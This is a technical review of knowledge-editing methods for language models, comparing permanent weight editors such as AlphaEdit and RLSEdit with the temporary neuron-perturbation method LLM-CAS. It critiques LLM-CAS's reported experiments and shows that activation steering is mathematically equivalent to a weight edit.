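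Even where AlphaEdit scored well, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the released code for generating text, but avoiding it fixed only the output of the unedited models. They could not tell whether the code or the edits caused the remaining incoherence. If the edits did, the usual scores miss a serious loss, because they compare the probabilities of short answers and don't test whether the model can write a paragraph.

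### Three other approaches

Lifelong normalization controls the size of each update by comparing it with all the edits so far. For every edit, the method records the key and the value gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move to make the wanted answer likelier. It joins the two into one vector $z$ and rescales each entry:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. An edit with an unusually large gradient therefore cannot change the weights by an equally unusual amount. The editor then solves for the update with a penalty on its size, much as MEMIT does.

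Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that several of the most durable editors, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, share this step. When they removed it, both editors collapsed in a run of 20,000 edits to Llama3-8B, made in 200 steps. They also found that the second half of the run went better when the first half had come before it, whereas accumulating damage would be expected to make it go worse. They attribute this to early edits improving the running averages. Assuming that the gradients drift more and more slowly as editing proceeds, they prove that successive updates then stay bounded in size and become nearly perpendicular to each other. Nobody can observe that drift directly, but the running estimates behaved as the assumption requires. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, UltraEdit nearly matched the unedited model on general capability.

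RLSEdit drops the idea of forbidding any direction. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, choose the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert K_i W - V_i \rVert^2 + \lambda^2 \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2 + \mu^2 \lVert K_0 W - V_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term covers every edit made so far, the second penalizes distance from the original weights $W_0$, and the third penalizes changes to the outputs for ordinary text. (In this formula keys are rows, so $W$ is on the right.) Each new edit updates one overall fit, using a recursive formula that avoids solving the whole problem again. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer in 90% of cases overall, but in 71% for the first 500 facts edited. The overall figure for AlphaEdit was 67%.

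Wang and colleagues also tested school mathematics (GSM8K), two sets of programming problems, MMLU and five language tasks at intervals during editing. RLSEdit preserved these abilities better than AlphaEdit, which performed similarly at first but dropped noticeably after many edits. The mathematics and programming tests matter because most other studies of long editing runs check only multiple-choice knowledge and short classification tasks, and in the early MEMIT results mathematics declined before MMLU did.

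*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves the shared feed-forward weights unchanged. It works on a newer kind of model that looks up short runs of tokens in a large table and adds the stored vectors to its computation, and it edits only those vectors. To correct where Alex works, for instance, it generates several phrasings of the fact to find the table entries each one would use. It might then alter the entry for "of Alex". It penalizes changes more heavily for entries that occur often in ordinary text.

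After EngramEdit made 5,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though it dropped more on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Most of the protection seems to come from where the edit is stored, because plain fine-tuning of the model's table entries for the subject also preserved most of the average. But after 2,000 edits, the fine-tuned edits carried over to only 59% of rephrasings, against 97% for EngramEdit. The method is limited because most existing models have no such table to edit.

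### Why results still disagree

The strongest recent evidence of collapse comes from *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested a dozen editors with 10,000 edits each and varied the batch size, the number of facts written in one update. When AlphaEdit wrote one CounterFact fact at a time, Llama3-8B scored zero on every editing measure, and its general abilities fell to the level of guessing within the first few thousand edits.

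The table compares these results for AlphaEdit with those of the other two groups. It shows how often the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new CounterFact answer than to the old one, so a ruined model scores about 50%.

| Model | Batch size | Source | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1 | Liu and colleagues (geometry-aware) | 50 | 50 | – |
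| Llama3-8B | 100 | Suresh and Hariharan | 99 | 49 | 69 |
| Llama3-8B | 100 | Wang and colleagues | – | – | 67 |
| GPT-J | 1 | Liu and colleagues (geometry-aware) | 100 | 99 | – |
| GPT-J | 100 | Suresh and Hariharan | 100 | 48 | 98 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | Liu and colleagues (geometry-aware) | 100 | 98 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | Suresh and Hariharan | 100 | 49 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | Wang and colleagues | – | – | 94 |

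The reproduction's figures for 5,000 edits look unreliable. All four models it tested at that point, including a smaller Llama, were at 48% or 49%, and GPT-J then recovered to 98%, which is hard to reconcile with real damage. GPT-J also reached 99% after 5,000 edits in the geometry-aware study, in a setting that should have been harder. A fault in the reproduction's runs would explain the pattern, though nobody has identified one. The decline of Llama3-8B on general tasks is better supported, because Suresh and Hariharan measured it every 1,000 edits and Wang and colleagues independently saw a late drop.

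Batch size accounts for the largest gap in the table. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 99% with batches of 100 and 50% with single edits. Writing 10,000 facts one at a time changes the weights 10,000 times, compared with 100 times in batches of 100, so small leaks have far more chances to accumulate. Each single edit also starts from a model that all the previous ones have altered. RLEdit showed the same sensitivity in the geometry-aware study. Despite its lifelong normalization, it scored zero on Llama3-8B with single edits, but it wrote 64% of the CounterFact facts in batches of 20. But larger batches don't always help. On GPT-2 XL with ZsRE facts, AlphaEdit's success fell from 64% with single edits to 35% with batches of 200.

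The results also depend on the model. Under the same settings, AlphaEdit reached 94% on Qwen2.5-7B and 67% on Llama3-8B. GPT-J looks robust in almost every study, partly because it has less capability to lose. Its MMLU score is about 25, roughly what random guessing gives, so that test could hardly reveal any damage. GPT-J does have some skill at sentiment analysis, and its accuracy there fell only from 77% to 76% after 5,000 single CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit.

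The damage also depends on which facts are edited. When AlphaEdit made 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama3-8B one at a time, it successfully wrote 84% of the new answers, and the model's sentiment accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.5%. With 5,000 CounterFact edits, it wrote none of the new answers, and sentiment accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance. CounterFact replaces true answers with false ones, which may require larger changes, but the study does not test that explanation.

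Some of the collapses also depend on settings that a user could change. In the geometry-aware study, HSE, a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, failed completely on Llama3-8B with CounterFact at every penalty strength up to 20,000 but worked tolerably at 50,000. Liu and colleagues changed only AlphaEdit's projection, replacing it with one that protects the directions carrying most of the variation in ordinary text. Success after 10,000 single edits rose from 0% to 78%.

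Their own editor, GEDIT, protects those main directions exactly and adjusts the penalty for each fact. Over the 10,000 edits with GEDIT, Llama3-8B's score on a sample of 200 MMLU questions fell from 62 to 58. At some stages GEDIT changed the layer's outputs on ordinary text by more in total than HSE did, yet it preserved unrelated answers better. Total leakage, which the BetaEdit paper measures, is therefore an imperfect guide to harm. This fits the earlier finding that disturbing a table's strongest channels does the most damage. Bingqing Liu, Wei Liu and Yuhua Li worked on both studies, so the evidence that AlphaEdit collapses under single edits comes largely from one team, which was also proposing alternatives to it.

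### Free text is harder

The benchmarks above consist of short facts with a clear subject, but in *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited whole passages, one at a time, and tested Qwen2.5-7B on general tasks after every 100 edits. Two older editors, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced its scores on sentiment analysis, grammar judgements and paraphrase detection to nearly zero by 100 edits. MOSE, a newer editor, had seriously lowered the scores by 200 edits and reduced them to nearly zero by 500. With ManiEdit, all three scores stayed within about one point of the unedited model's throughout. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit.

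Editing in a longer text means writing more into the weights, but the damage may depend more on which token supplies the key. Methods that edit short facts take the key from the subject, which usually differs from one edit to the next. AnyEdit splits a passage into fixed-length chunks and takes a key from the last token of each, where the activations mix much of the preceding text. ManiEdit argues that such keys lie close to the average of all keys, so changing their outputs disturbs the outputs of many others. It ends chunks at tokens with more distinctive keys and also penalizes changes along heavily used directions.

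A BetaEdit experiment on ordinary CounterFact facts supports this explanation. With keys from the subject and protection for earlier edits, Llama3-8B still produced 96% of the new answers and scored 60 on MMLU after 2,000 edits. With keys from the last token of the prompt, it produced only 55% of the new answers after 300 edits, and by 2,000 edits the model was ruined. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily and each edit disturbs the others.

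### What a fair comparison would use

Permanent editing no longer has to cause heavy forgetting. Most early methods left other abilities nearly unchanged up to about 20 edits. At least five recent editors (BetaEdit, GEDIT, RLSEdit, UltraEdit and, on suitable models, EngramEdit) have kept most of the general capability that their authors measured after editing thousands of short facts. Beating only ROME, plain MEMIT or an untuned AlphaEdit therefore does not show that a temporary method causes less forgetting than permanent editing.

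A fair baseline for a temporary method is one of these newer editors, tuned for the same model and given the same corrections in the same order and batch size. If users report errors one by one and need each fixed immediately, the baseline should make one edit at a time, the setting where permanent methods are weakest. If corrections can wait until a hundred accumulate, batches of a hundred are fair. For corrections written as free text, ManiEdit is a better baseline than an editor designed for short facts.

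The comparison also has to measure general capability in the same run, because a model can learn the edits while losing that capability. After 5,000 single CounterFact edits with HSE, Llama3-8B still gave 87% of the new answers, but its sentiment accuracy had fallen from 96.5% to 54%. After 500 edits, MOSE reproduced the edited passages in one benchmark almost as well as ManiEdit did, but Qwen2.5-7B could no longer do the general tasks. The evidence on how permanent editing affects capability is incomplete, since few of these studies test mathematics, coding or extended writing, and most use models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

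## How temporary neuron perturbation works in LLM-CAS, and what its experiments show

LLM-CAS changes a model's neuron activations for one answer at a time, and a separately trained network selects which neurons to change and how. Zhang and colleagues published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, after a December 2025 preprint. They conclude that it corrects hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, "without harming general model behavior".

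### The methods it builds on

Zhang and colleagues compare LLM-CAS with ITI, CAA and SADI, which also leave the model's weights unchanged. ITI acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a simple classifier on each head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. The best classifier was right 83.3% of the time, while many did no better than guessing. ITI selects the $K$ heads with the best classifiers (48 in the main setting) and adds a fixed vector, $\alpha\sigma\theta$, to each head's output at every token of every answer. For each head, $\theta$ is the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, $\sigma$ is the spread of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the intervention strength.

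CAA adds one steering vector at one layer. To build it, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and gave the model each one twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the wanted behaviour and once in the other letter. The vector is the average difference in the layer's activations at that letter:

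$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \big[a(p, c_p) - a(p, c_n)\big]$$

where $p$ is the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the wanted and unwanted letters. While the model answers, CAA adds a multiple of $v$ at every position after the user's prompt. Larger multiples made the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept them small.

SADI adjusts the change to the input. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, also begin with activation differences between right and wrong answers, but they use them only to choose where to intervene. A mask $M$ is 1 for the $K$ components with the largest average difference and 0 for the rest. The new activations are

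$$a' = a + \delta\,(a \odot M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $\delta = 0.5$, a selected neuron at 2 rises to 3, and one at 0 stays at 0. The size of the change therefore depends on how active each component already is, but $K$ and $\delta$ stay fixed for a given task.

### From an input to a perturbation

LLM-CAS replaces these fixed rules with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually learns to favour actions with higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues train the agent on "bad cases", inputs that the model gets wrong. Their example comes from Story Cloze, a set of four-sentence stories for which the model must choose between two endings. In the story, Rick grows up in a troubled household, finds little family support and turns to gangs. Ending A is "He is happy now" and ending B is "He joined a gang",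 which they mark as correct. If the model picks A, the story is a bad case.

The agent first receives a list of numbers called the state:

$$s_t = [\,\mathrm{Emb}(x),\; S_{\mathrm{baseline}},\; S_{\mathrm{best}},\; t_{\mathrm{norm}}\,]$$

$\mathrm{Emb}(x)$ summarizes Rick's story as numbers. $S_{\mathrm{baseline}}$ contains the scores for the model's unperturbed answer, such as hallucination, relevance and fluency. $S_{\mathrm{best}}$ contains the best scores of any attempt so far, and $t_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is the rescaled number of attempts.

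For its high-level choice, the agent then draws one of several groups of neurons, using probabilities assigned by a small network. The groups come from work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who adapted a brain-scanning procedure for finding language areas and applied it to language models. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), switching off the units this procedure found significantly impaired models on linguistic tasks. Perturbing such a group could therefore affect much more than one story. Suppose the agent draws the "Language Network", the only group Zhang and colleagues name.

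A second network makes the low-level choice. Given the state and the chosen group, it selects a type of perturbation (such as adding noise, setting activations to zero or scaling them) and a size from a fixed list. Suppose it selects scaling by a factor of two.

A mask determines how strongly this affects each neuron in the group. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ of group $k$, the mask value is

$$M_{k,l}(i) = \sigma\big(\theta_{k,l}(i)/\tau\big)$$

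where $\theta_{k,l}(i)$ is a learned number, $\tau$ sets how sharply the mask separates neurons, and $\sigma$ here is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These values are the same for every input. To fit them to Rick's story, LLM-CAS computes an attribution score for each neuron, which estimates how much that neuron contributed to the model's output on this input. It rescales the absolute scores to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies:

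$$M^{\mathrm{op}}_{k,l}(i) = M_{k,l}(i)\cdot \mathrm{normalize}\big(|\mathrm{Attr}_l(x,i)|\big)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron with a learned value of 0.9 and an attribution of 0.5 gets a mask value of 0.45, their product. A neuron with the same learned value but an attribution of 0.02 gets 0.018 and hardly changes. A neuron with a high attribution for this story but a learned value of 0.01 also hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues do not define exactly how the mask, the type and the size combine. On a natural reading, doubling with a mask value of 0.45 multiplies the neuron's activation by 1.45.

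The model answers again with the altered activations. If it picks B, the agent earns a reward. Otherwise, the agent can update the state and try another perturbation.

### How the agent and the mask learn

The reward for an attempt is

$$R_t = w_h\,\Delta H_t + w_r\,\Delta R_t + w_f\,\Delta F_t + R_{\mathrm{exp},t}$$

$\Delta H_t$ is the drop in the hallucination score compared with the unperturbed answer, and $\Delta R_t$ and $\Delta F_t$ are the changes in relevance and fluency. The weights $w$ set how much each counts. If hallucination falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and relevance falls from 0.8 to 0.7, then with weights of 1 and 0.5 the reward is $0.4 - 0.05 = 0.35$. The last term is an exploration bonus, meant mainly for attempts that do not beat the best hallucination score so far. On multiple-choice tasks, the reward depends on whether the chosen option is correct.

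For free-form answers, the scores come from a judge model, Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Most of the experiments correct a model of the same family and size. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the judge may not lower the score for it, and may even lower the score for a correction. Zhang and colleagues use changes in score, which reduces the effect of constant biases but not of a specific falsehood the judge has learned. For the final TruthfulQA results, they instead use separate models trained to judge answers on that benchmark.

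Both of the agent's networks learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the agent's choices. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the updated network gives to an action, divided by the probability it gave before the update. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's own forecast. PPO maximizes the average of

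$$\min\big(r_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

If scaling the language group worked better than predicted, training makes that choice more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rising once the choice is 1.2 times as likely as before, which limits how much one lucky result can change the policy.

The mask has its own objective. Training raises the expected reward while penalizing the sum of the mask values and the number of values above a threshold:

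$$L_{\mathrm{mask}} = -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda_1 \sum_{k,l}\lVert M_{k,l}\rVert_1 + \lambda_0 \sum_{k,l}\#\{i : M_{k,l}(i) > \epsilon_{\mathrm{th}}\}$$

The penalties push the system to correct an answer by changing few neurons, but neither this objective nor the reward measures how the same perturbation would affect the model's output on unrelated inputs. MEMIT's objective does include a term of that kind.

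The whole process depends on a correct answer key, but the paper's example about Rick marks the wrong ending as correct. In the Story Cloze dataset, the story includes sentences missing from the example, which say that Rick was shot in a robbery and reformed, and the right ending is A. The error may be only in the figure, but if the training data had it too, training would reward the agent for moving the model from the right ending to the wrong one.

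### What the system needs when it answers

Training LLM-CAS requires knowing which answers are wrong, but a deployed system usually lacks this information. Zhang and colleagues also describe the system's input state in two incompatible ways. In their introduction, the state includes the hallucinated answer and a small set of reference examples. The full definition omits both and adds the scores of the unperturbed answer and the best attempt so far.

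For free-form questions, the full definition could work in practice, because the judge receives only the question and the system's answer, not the correct answer. But the system would have to generate an ordinary answer and have the judge score it before generating a perturbed one. If the system made several attempts, the judge would have to score each one.

Multiple-choice questions are more of a problem. If $S_{\mathrm{baseline}}$ records whether the unperturbed choice was correct, the agent receives information from the answer key. When a question has only two endings, knowing that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they withheld this information during testing. In describing the test, they write, "We format each question with the correct answer as a prompt." Read literally, this means the test question includes the answer. It more likely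 refers to the examples used for locating neurons, because SADI, whose evaluation they follow, joins questions to correct answers for that purpose.

Attribution raises a similar question because a method such as integrated gradients explains the score of a chosen output, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether that output is the model's own answer or the correct one. A deployed system would have only the model's own answer.

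In a version of LLM-CAS with random perturbations, accuracy on the sentiment test SST-2 fell from the unmodified model's 88.6% to 80.2%. Perturbing neurons only on questions that the model got wrong could not have lowered accuracy. At least in that experiment, the system must also have perturbed neurons on questions that the model would have answered correctly, so it had no gate that reliably left those questions alone.

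Zhang and colleagues give running times only as a chart, with separate entries for the agent's decision, the mask and the model's own computation, but no separate entry for the judge. The chart's scale ends at 30 milliseconds for multiple-choice questions and at two seconds for free-form answers. Integrated gradients usually takes dozens of passes through the model for each input, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the mask's time includes those passes. Readers therefore can't tell how much slower a complete correction would be than an ordinary answer.

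### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The main experiments use seven datasets: Story Cloze, SST-2, BoolQ, Winogrande, TriviaQA, ToxiGen and TruthfulQA. In Winogrande, a model must use common sense to fill a blank with one of two options. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and ToxiGen tests for hateful text. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives a truthful option the highest probability. In its free-form part, judges rate separately whether an answer is truthful and whether it is informative.

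The table gives the results in percent. Higher is better except for toxicity. Zhang and colleagues report every column except "SADI, heads", which comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Test | Unmodified | ITI | CAA | SADI, neurons | SADI, heads | LLM-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 65.06 | 68.50 | 74.65 | 67.57 | 79.75 | 76.04 |
| SST-2 | 88.63 | 91.38 | 91.16 | 88.69 | 92.20 | 91.30 |
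| BoolQ | 70.52 | 74.10 | 74.98 | 70.40 | 74.35 | 74.47 |
| Winogrande | 50.91 | 52.80 | 52.64 | 51.93 | 53.04 | 52.90 |
| TriviaQA | 41.60 | 42.80 | 43.20 | 43.50 | 44.00 | 44.31 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 33.41 | 34.64 | 34.03 | 34.88 | 35.90 | 35.47 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 66.83 | – | 71.60 | 74.54 | 77.72 | 75.12 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 99.51 | – | 83.84 | 93.51 | 98.53 | 94.22 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity | 49.71 | 45.27 | 49.71 | 17.14 | 34.50 | 47.63 |

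LLM-CAS improves on the unmodified model in every row except informativeness. The largest gain is 11 points on Story Cloze, which would be about 166 more correct endings on the 1,511 stories that Wang and colleagues used. The gains on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA MC1 are between two and three points. Zhang and colleagues report no error margins or repeated runs, so gains this small may not be reliable.

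The paper also claims that LLM-CAS consistently outperforms all competing methods on multiple-choice tasks, but in its own results ITI scores slightly higher on SST-2 and CAA on BoolQ. Averaged over the four multiple-choice tasks, LLM-CAS scores 73.68, about a third of a point more than CAA's 73.36, even though CAA uses only one fixed vector while LLM-CAS uses an agent, a learned mask and a new attribution for every input.

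The comparison with SADI is weaker still. Wang and colleagues tested versions of SADI that act on neurons, attention heads or hidden states. The scores that Zhang and colleagues list under "SADI" match those of the neuron version to two decimal places. Comparing two methods that both act on neurons is reasonable, but the version that acts on heads did better overall. It beats LLM-CAS everywhere in the table except BoolQ and TriviaQA, and it gains more on truthfulness while losing only one point of informativeness.

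The figures for the unmodified model, ITI and CAA also match Wang and colleagues' exactly, so they probably come from that paper rather than new runs. Reusing them is valid only if LLM-CAS was tested on the same questions, and its TriviaQA score suggests that it was not. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 questions, so any score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.1, as the older scores are. LLM-CAS's score of 44.31 could be an average over several runs or come from a different set of questions. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the data splits, but neither the preprint nor the published version includes any appendices.

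How the data is split matters especially for TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues used all 817 questions both to choose which components to change and to test the result, which probably inflates SADI's results. Li and colleagues avoided this with ITI by finding directions on one half of the questions and testing on the other. Without the data splits, readers can't tell whether LLM-CAS kept its test questions separate.

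### Results on two other models

Zhang and colleagues repeated three of the multiple-choice tests on Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B.

| Model | Story Cloze | SST-2 | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.51 | 90.33 | 58.96 |
| Mistral-7B with LLM-CAS | 34.41 | 90.45 | 59.80 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 60.95 | 74.08 | 48.46 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B with LLM-CAS | 69.76 | 79.19 | 49.71 |

Every score rises, and the LLM-CAS paper takes this as evidence that the method works across architectures. It also suggests that the large Story Cloze gains show a particular strength in narrative coherence. But Mistral's starting Story Cloze score of 21.51% can't measure how well it understands stories, because guessing between two endings gives about 50%. Even the corrected model remains well below that. Wang and colleagues found that a Mistral-7B model scored 84.80% on COPA, a similar two-choice test of cause and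 effect.

The below-chance score most likely comes from a problem with the answer format or the answer key. If the scoring counts anything other than "A" or "B" as wrong, a model that begins its reply with another word fails even when its answer is correct. A perturbation that makes it output one of the letters more often would then raise the score without correcting any mistaken answers. A reversed key could also explain the score, because it would turn 78.49% into 21.51%. Neither explanation has been tested, but if either is right, the 13-point rise is poor evidence that LLM-CAS corrects hallucinations.

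The Winogrande results have a milder version of the problem, since Gemma scores slightly below chance both before and after correction. Its gains on SST-2 and Story Cloze are more convincing because they are large and start from above-chance scores.

### What random perturbations do

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned mask with randomly selected neurons, replaced the agent's choices with random ones, and then did both. The table also includes the unmodified model for comparison.

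| Version | Average | Story Cloze | BoolQ | SST-2 | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68.78 | 65.06 | 70.52 | 88.63 | 50.91 |
| Full LLM-CAS | 73.68 | 76.04 | 74.47 | 91.30 | 52.90 |
| Random mask | 68.84 | 70.20 | 67.10 | 86.73 | 51.32 |
| Random actions | 65.70 | 66.87 | 64.32 | 82.45 | 49.15 |
| Random mask and actions | 63.41 | 63.41 | 62.05 | 80.18 | 47.98 |

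The mask and the choice of actions both contribute. Randomizing the mask lowers the average score by 4.84 points, and randomizing the actions lowers it by 7.98. Randomizing both lowers it by 10.27 points, less than the 12.82-point sum of the separate drops, although Zhang and colleagues claim that the combined effect exceeds that sum.

Fully random perturbations lower the unmodified model's average score by more than five points, and its scores on SST-2 and BoolQ by more than eight. When the learned mask selects the neurons but the type and size of perturbation are random, scores on those two tasks still fall by about six points each. A temporary perturbation can therefore make the model worse, and avoiding this depends on the agent choosing well. The agent evidently does so on the four tasks it was trained for. On unfamiliar inputs it would probably do less harm than random choices, but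 no experiment shows how well it chooses when the input comes from another kind of task.

With a random mask, the model still scores 70.20 on Story Cloze, which keeps about half of the full improvement. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in their tests of SADI that amplifying randomly chosen attention heads raised the Story Cloze score from 65.06 to 71.87. So a good part of the headline gain seems not to require finding the neurons responsible for an error. The unmodified model may favour one answer letter, and many kinds of disturbance may weaken that bias. Counting how often each version answers "A" would test this.

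### Whether general behaviour survives

Part of the case for LLM-CAS is its design, which gives good reason to expect less lasting damage than from a long series of weight edits by early methods such as ROME. LLM-CAS does not change the model's weights, so perturbations made for different answers do not accumulate as ROME's edits do. The sparsity penalties and attribution scores both narrow each intervention, and the reward discourages corrections that make an answer irrelevant or hard to read.

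They give much weaker reason to expect no loss of capability while the perturbation is active. Even a few changes can do great harm, as the single KN edit to LLaMA-1 showed. Rewarding relevance and fluency protects the answer being corrected, but it can't show whether the same system would introduce errors into a calculation or a piece of code.

Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. All seven of their datasets cover tasks on which they set out to improve performance. They do not measure mathematics, programming or instruction following, and they do not test the model on one task while an agent trained on another is active. They also omit MMLU, although the SADI paper, whose evaluation they follow, includes it. The ITI and CAA papers both report MMLU results under interventions designed for other purposes. The appendix that Zhang and colleagues cite for further ablations covers reward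 functions and other design choices, so it probably does not include such a test either.

The informativeness score is the closest the experiments come to measuring a side effect. It falls from 99.51% to 94.22%, so if they used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, about 47 answers were uninformative instead of four. The benchmark measures informativeness because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "no comment" every time. In the same test, LLM-CAS made about 68 more answers truthful, but up to 43 of those may have stopped being false only because they became uninformative. The product of the two scores still rises, from 66.50 to 70.78, so evasion probably does not explain the whole improvement. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues break the scores down by type of question. Informativeness is lowest, at 89.8%, on factual questions,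 where a user would most want an answer.

The agent itself could also forget. Its networks and masks have their own weights, and the same weights are used for many inputs, so training the agent on new bad cases could make it worse at correcting old ones, even though the language model is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues do not test for this.

The experiments also don't compare LLM-CAS with any weight editor, such as ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit or a newer method. The LLM-CAS paper concludes that it outperforms "static edits", but the static methods in its tables are ITI and CAA, which leave the weights unchanged. The SADI paper includes results for one permanent method, ordinary fine-tuning on each task's training data. Wang and colleagues found that it brought the same Llama model to 96.49% on Story Cloze and 78.37% on Winogrande, against 76.04% and 52.90% for LLM-CAS. Fine-tuning needed more training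 data, and they did not measure its effect on the model's performance on other tasks.

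## Whether a temporary intervention differs from a weight edit

The case for LLM-CAS rests on the idea that changing activations is gentler than changing weights. In the simplest cases, though, the two are the same computation. They differ in how long the change lasts and which inputs it affects.

### A steering vector is a changed bias

A linear step inside a model multiplies its input $h$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$, called the bias. The bias counts among the model's weights, because the model learns it in training and adds it whatever the input. Adding a steering vector $v$ with intervention strength $m$ to the output gives

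$$h' = Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)$$

Replacing $b$ with $b + mv$ gives the same output for every input as adding $mv$ to the activation, because the two expressions differ only in where the brackets go.

If $W$ is the identity matrix, $h = (1, 2)$, $b = 0$, $v = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $m = 2$, the layer outputs $(1, 2)$ and steering adds $mv = (1, -1)$ to give $(2, 1)$. A weight edit changes the bias to $(1, -1)$, so the layer outputs $(2, 1)$ directly. Both methods also turn the input $(3, 0)$ into $(4, -1)$.

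A bias acts at every token, so adding a vector exactly matches a bias edit only if the vector is also added at every token. CAA adds its vector only after the user's prompt, whereas a changed bias would also alter how the model processes the prompt. Some models, including Llama, have no bias in their feed-forward blocks, so an engineer would have to add one.

Perturbing neurons is also equivalent to editing weights, in this case $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 1.45 has the same effect as multiplying its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ by 1.45, and setting the activation to zero is the same as deleting the column. If the factors stay the same throughout an answer, scaling neurons as LLM-CAS does is equivalent to a weight edit that lasts for that answer.

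### One formula for three methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight updates and steering into a common formula:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning a chosen layer changes both $W$ and $b$. LoRA, a more efficient form of fine-tuning, leaves $W$ fixed and learns two small matrices whose product, $BA$, serves as $\Delta W$. Steering changes only $b$. For $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning can change about 10.2 million numbers, LoRA with a rank of 8 (the dimension $B$ and $A$ share) learns 64,000, and a steering vector has 1,600.

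The change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h_i + m_2\,\Delta b$$

Only the first term depends on the input. In the earlier two-key example, ROME's edit shifted the overlapping key's output by 60% of the correction and did not shift the perpendicular key's output. A steering vector of $(1, 0)$ shifts both outputs by the full correction. A constant vector is therefore less selective than the weight edit, whose effect shrinks as keys become less similar.

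An always-on vector can therefore harm unrelated inputs, as a weight edit can. The amount of harm depends on the size of the shift and how later layers process it. Xu and colleagues found that stronger settings of all three methods made text less usable in a similar pattern. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) uses the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a drop in MMLU scores under steering, although such a drop ends when the vector is removed.

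### Where the equivalence breaks down

A weight update usually shifts different inputs by different amounts, which a constant vector cannot do. An intervention that depends on the input can come much closer. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how close by comparing small changes to a feed-forward block. Let $a = W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top}x$ be the neurons' inputs and $f'(a)$ the steepness of each neuron's response. Shifting the block's input by $\Delta x$ changes its output by approximately

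$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\big[f'(a)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top}\Delta x)\big]$$

while fine-tuning its weights changes the output by approximately

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\big[f'(a)\odot(\Delta W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top}x)\big] + \Delta W_{\mathrm{down}}\,f(a)$$

The bracketed parts are equal if the shift changes the neurons' inputs as the new $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ would. The last term comes from changing $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, the matrix that ROME and MEMIT edit, and steering before the block has no equivalent term. Steering after the block can add that term directly. Adila and colleagues reach the same result for the slightly more complicated blocks in current Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

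These formulas hold only for small changes, because they leave out products of changes. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. Raising each weight by 10% multiplies the output by 1.21, close to the 1.2 that the formulas give. Doubling both weights multiplies the output by 4, but the formulas give 3.

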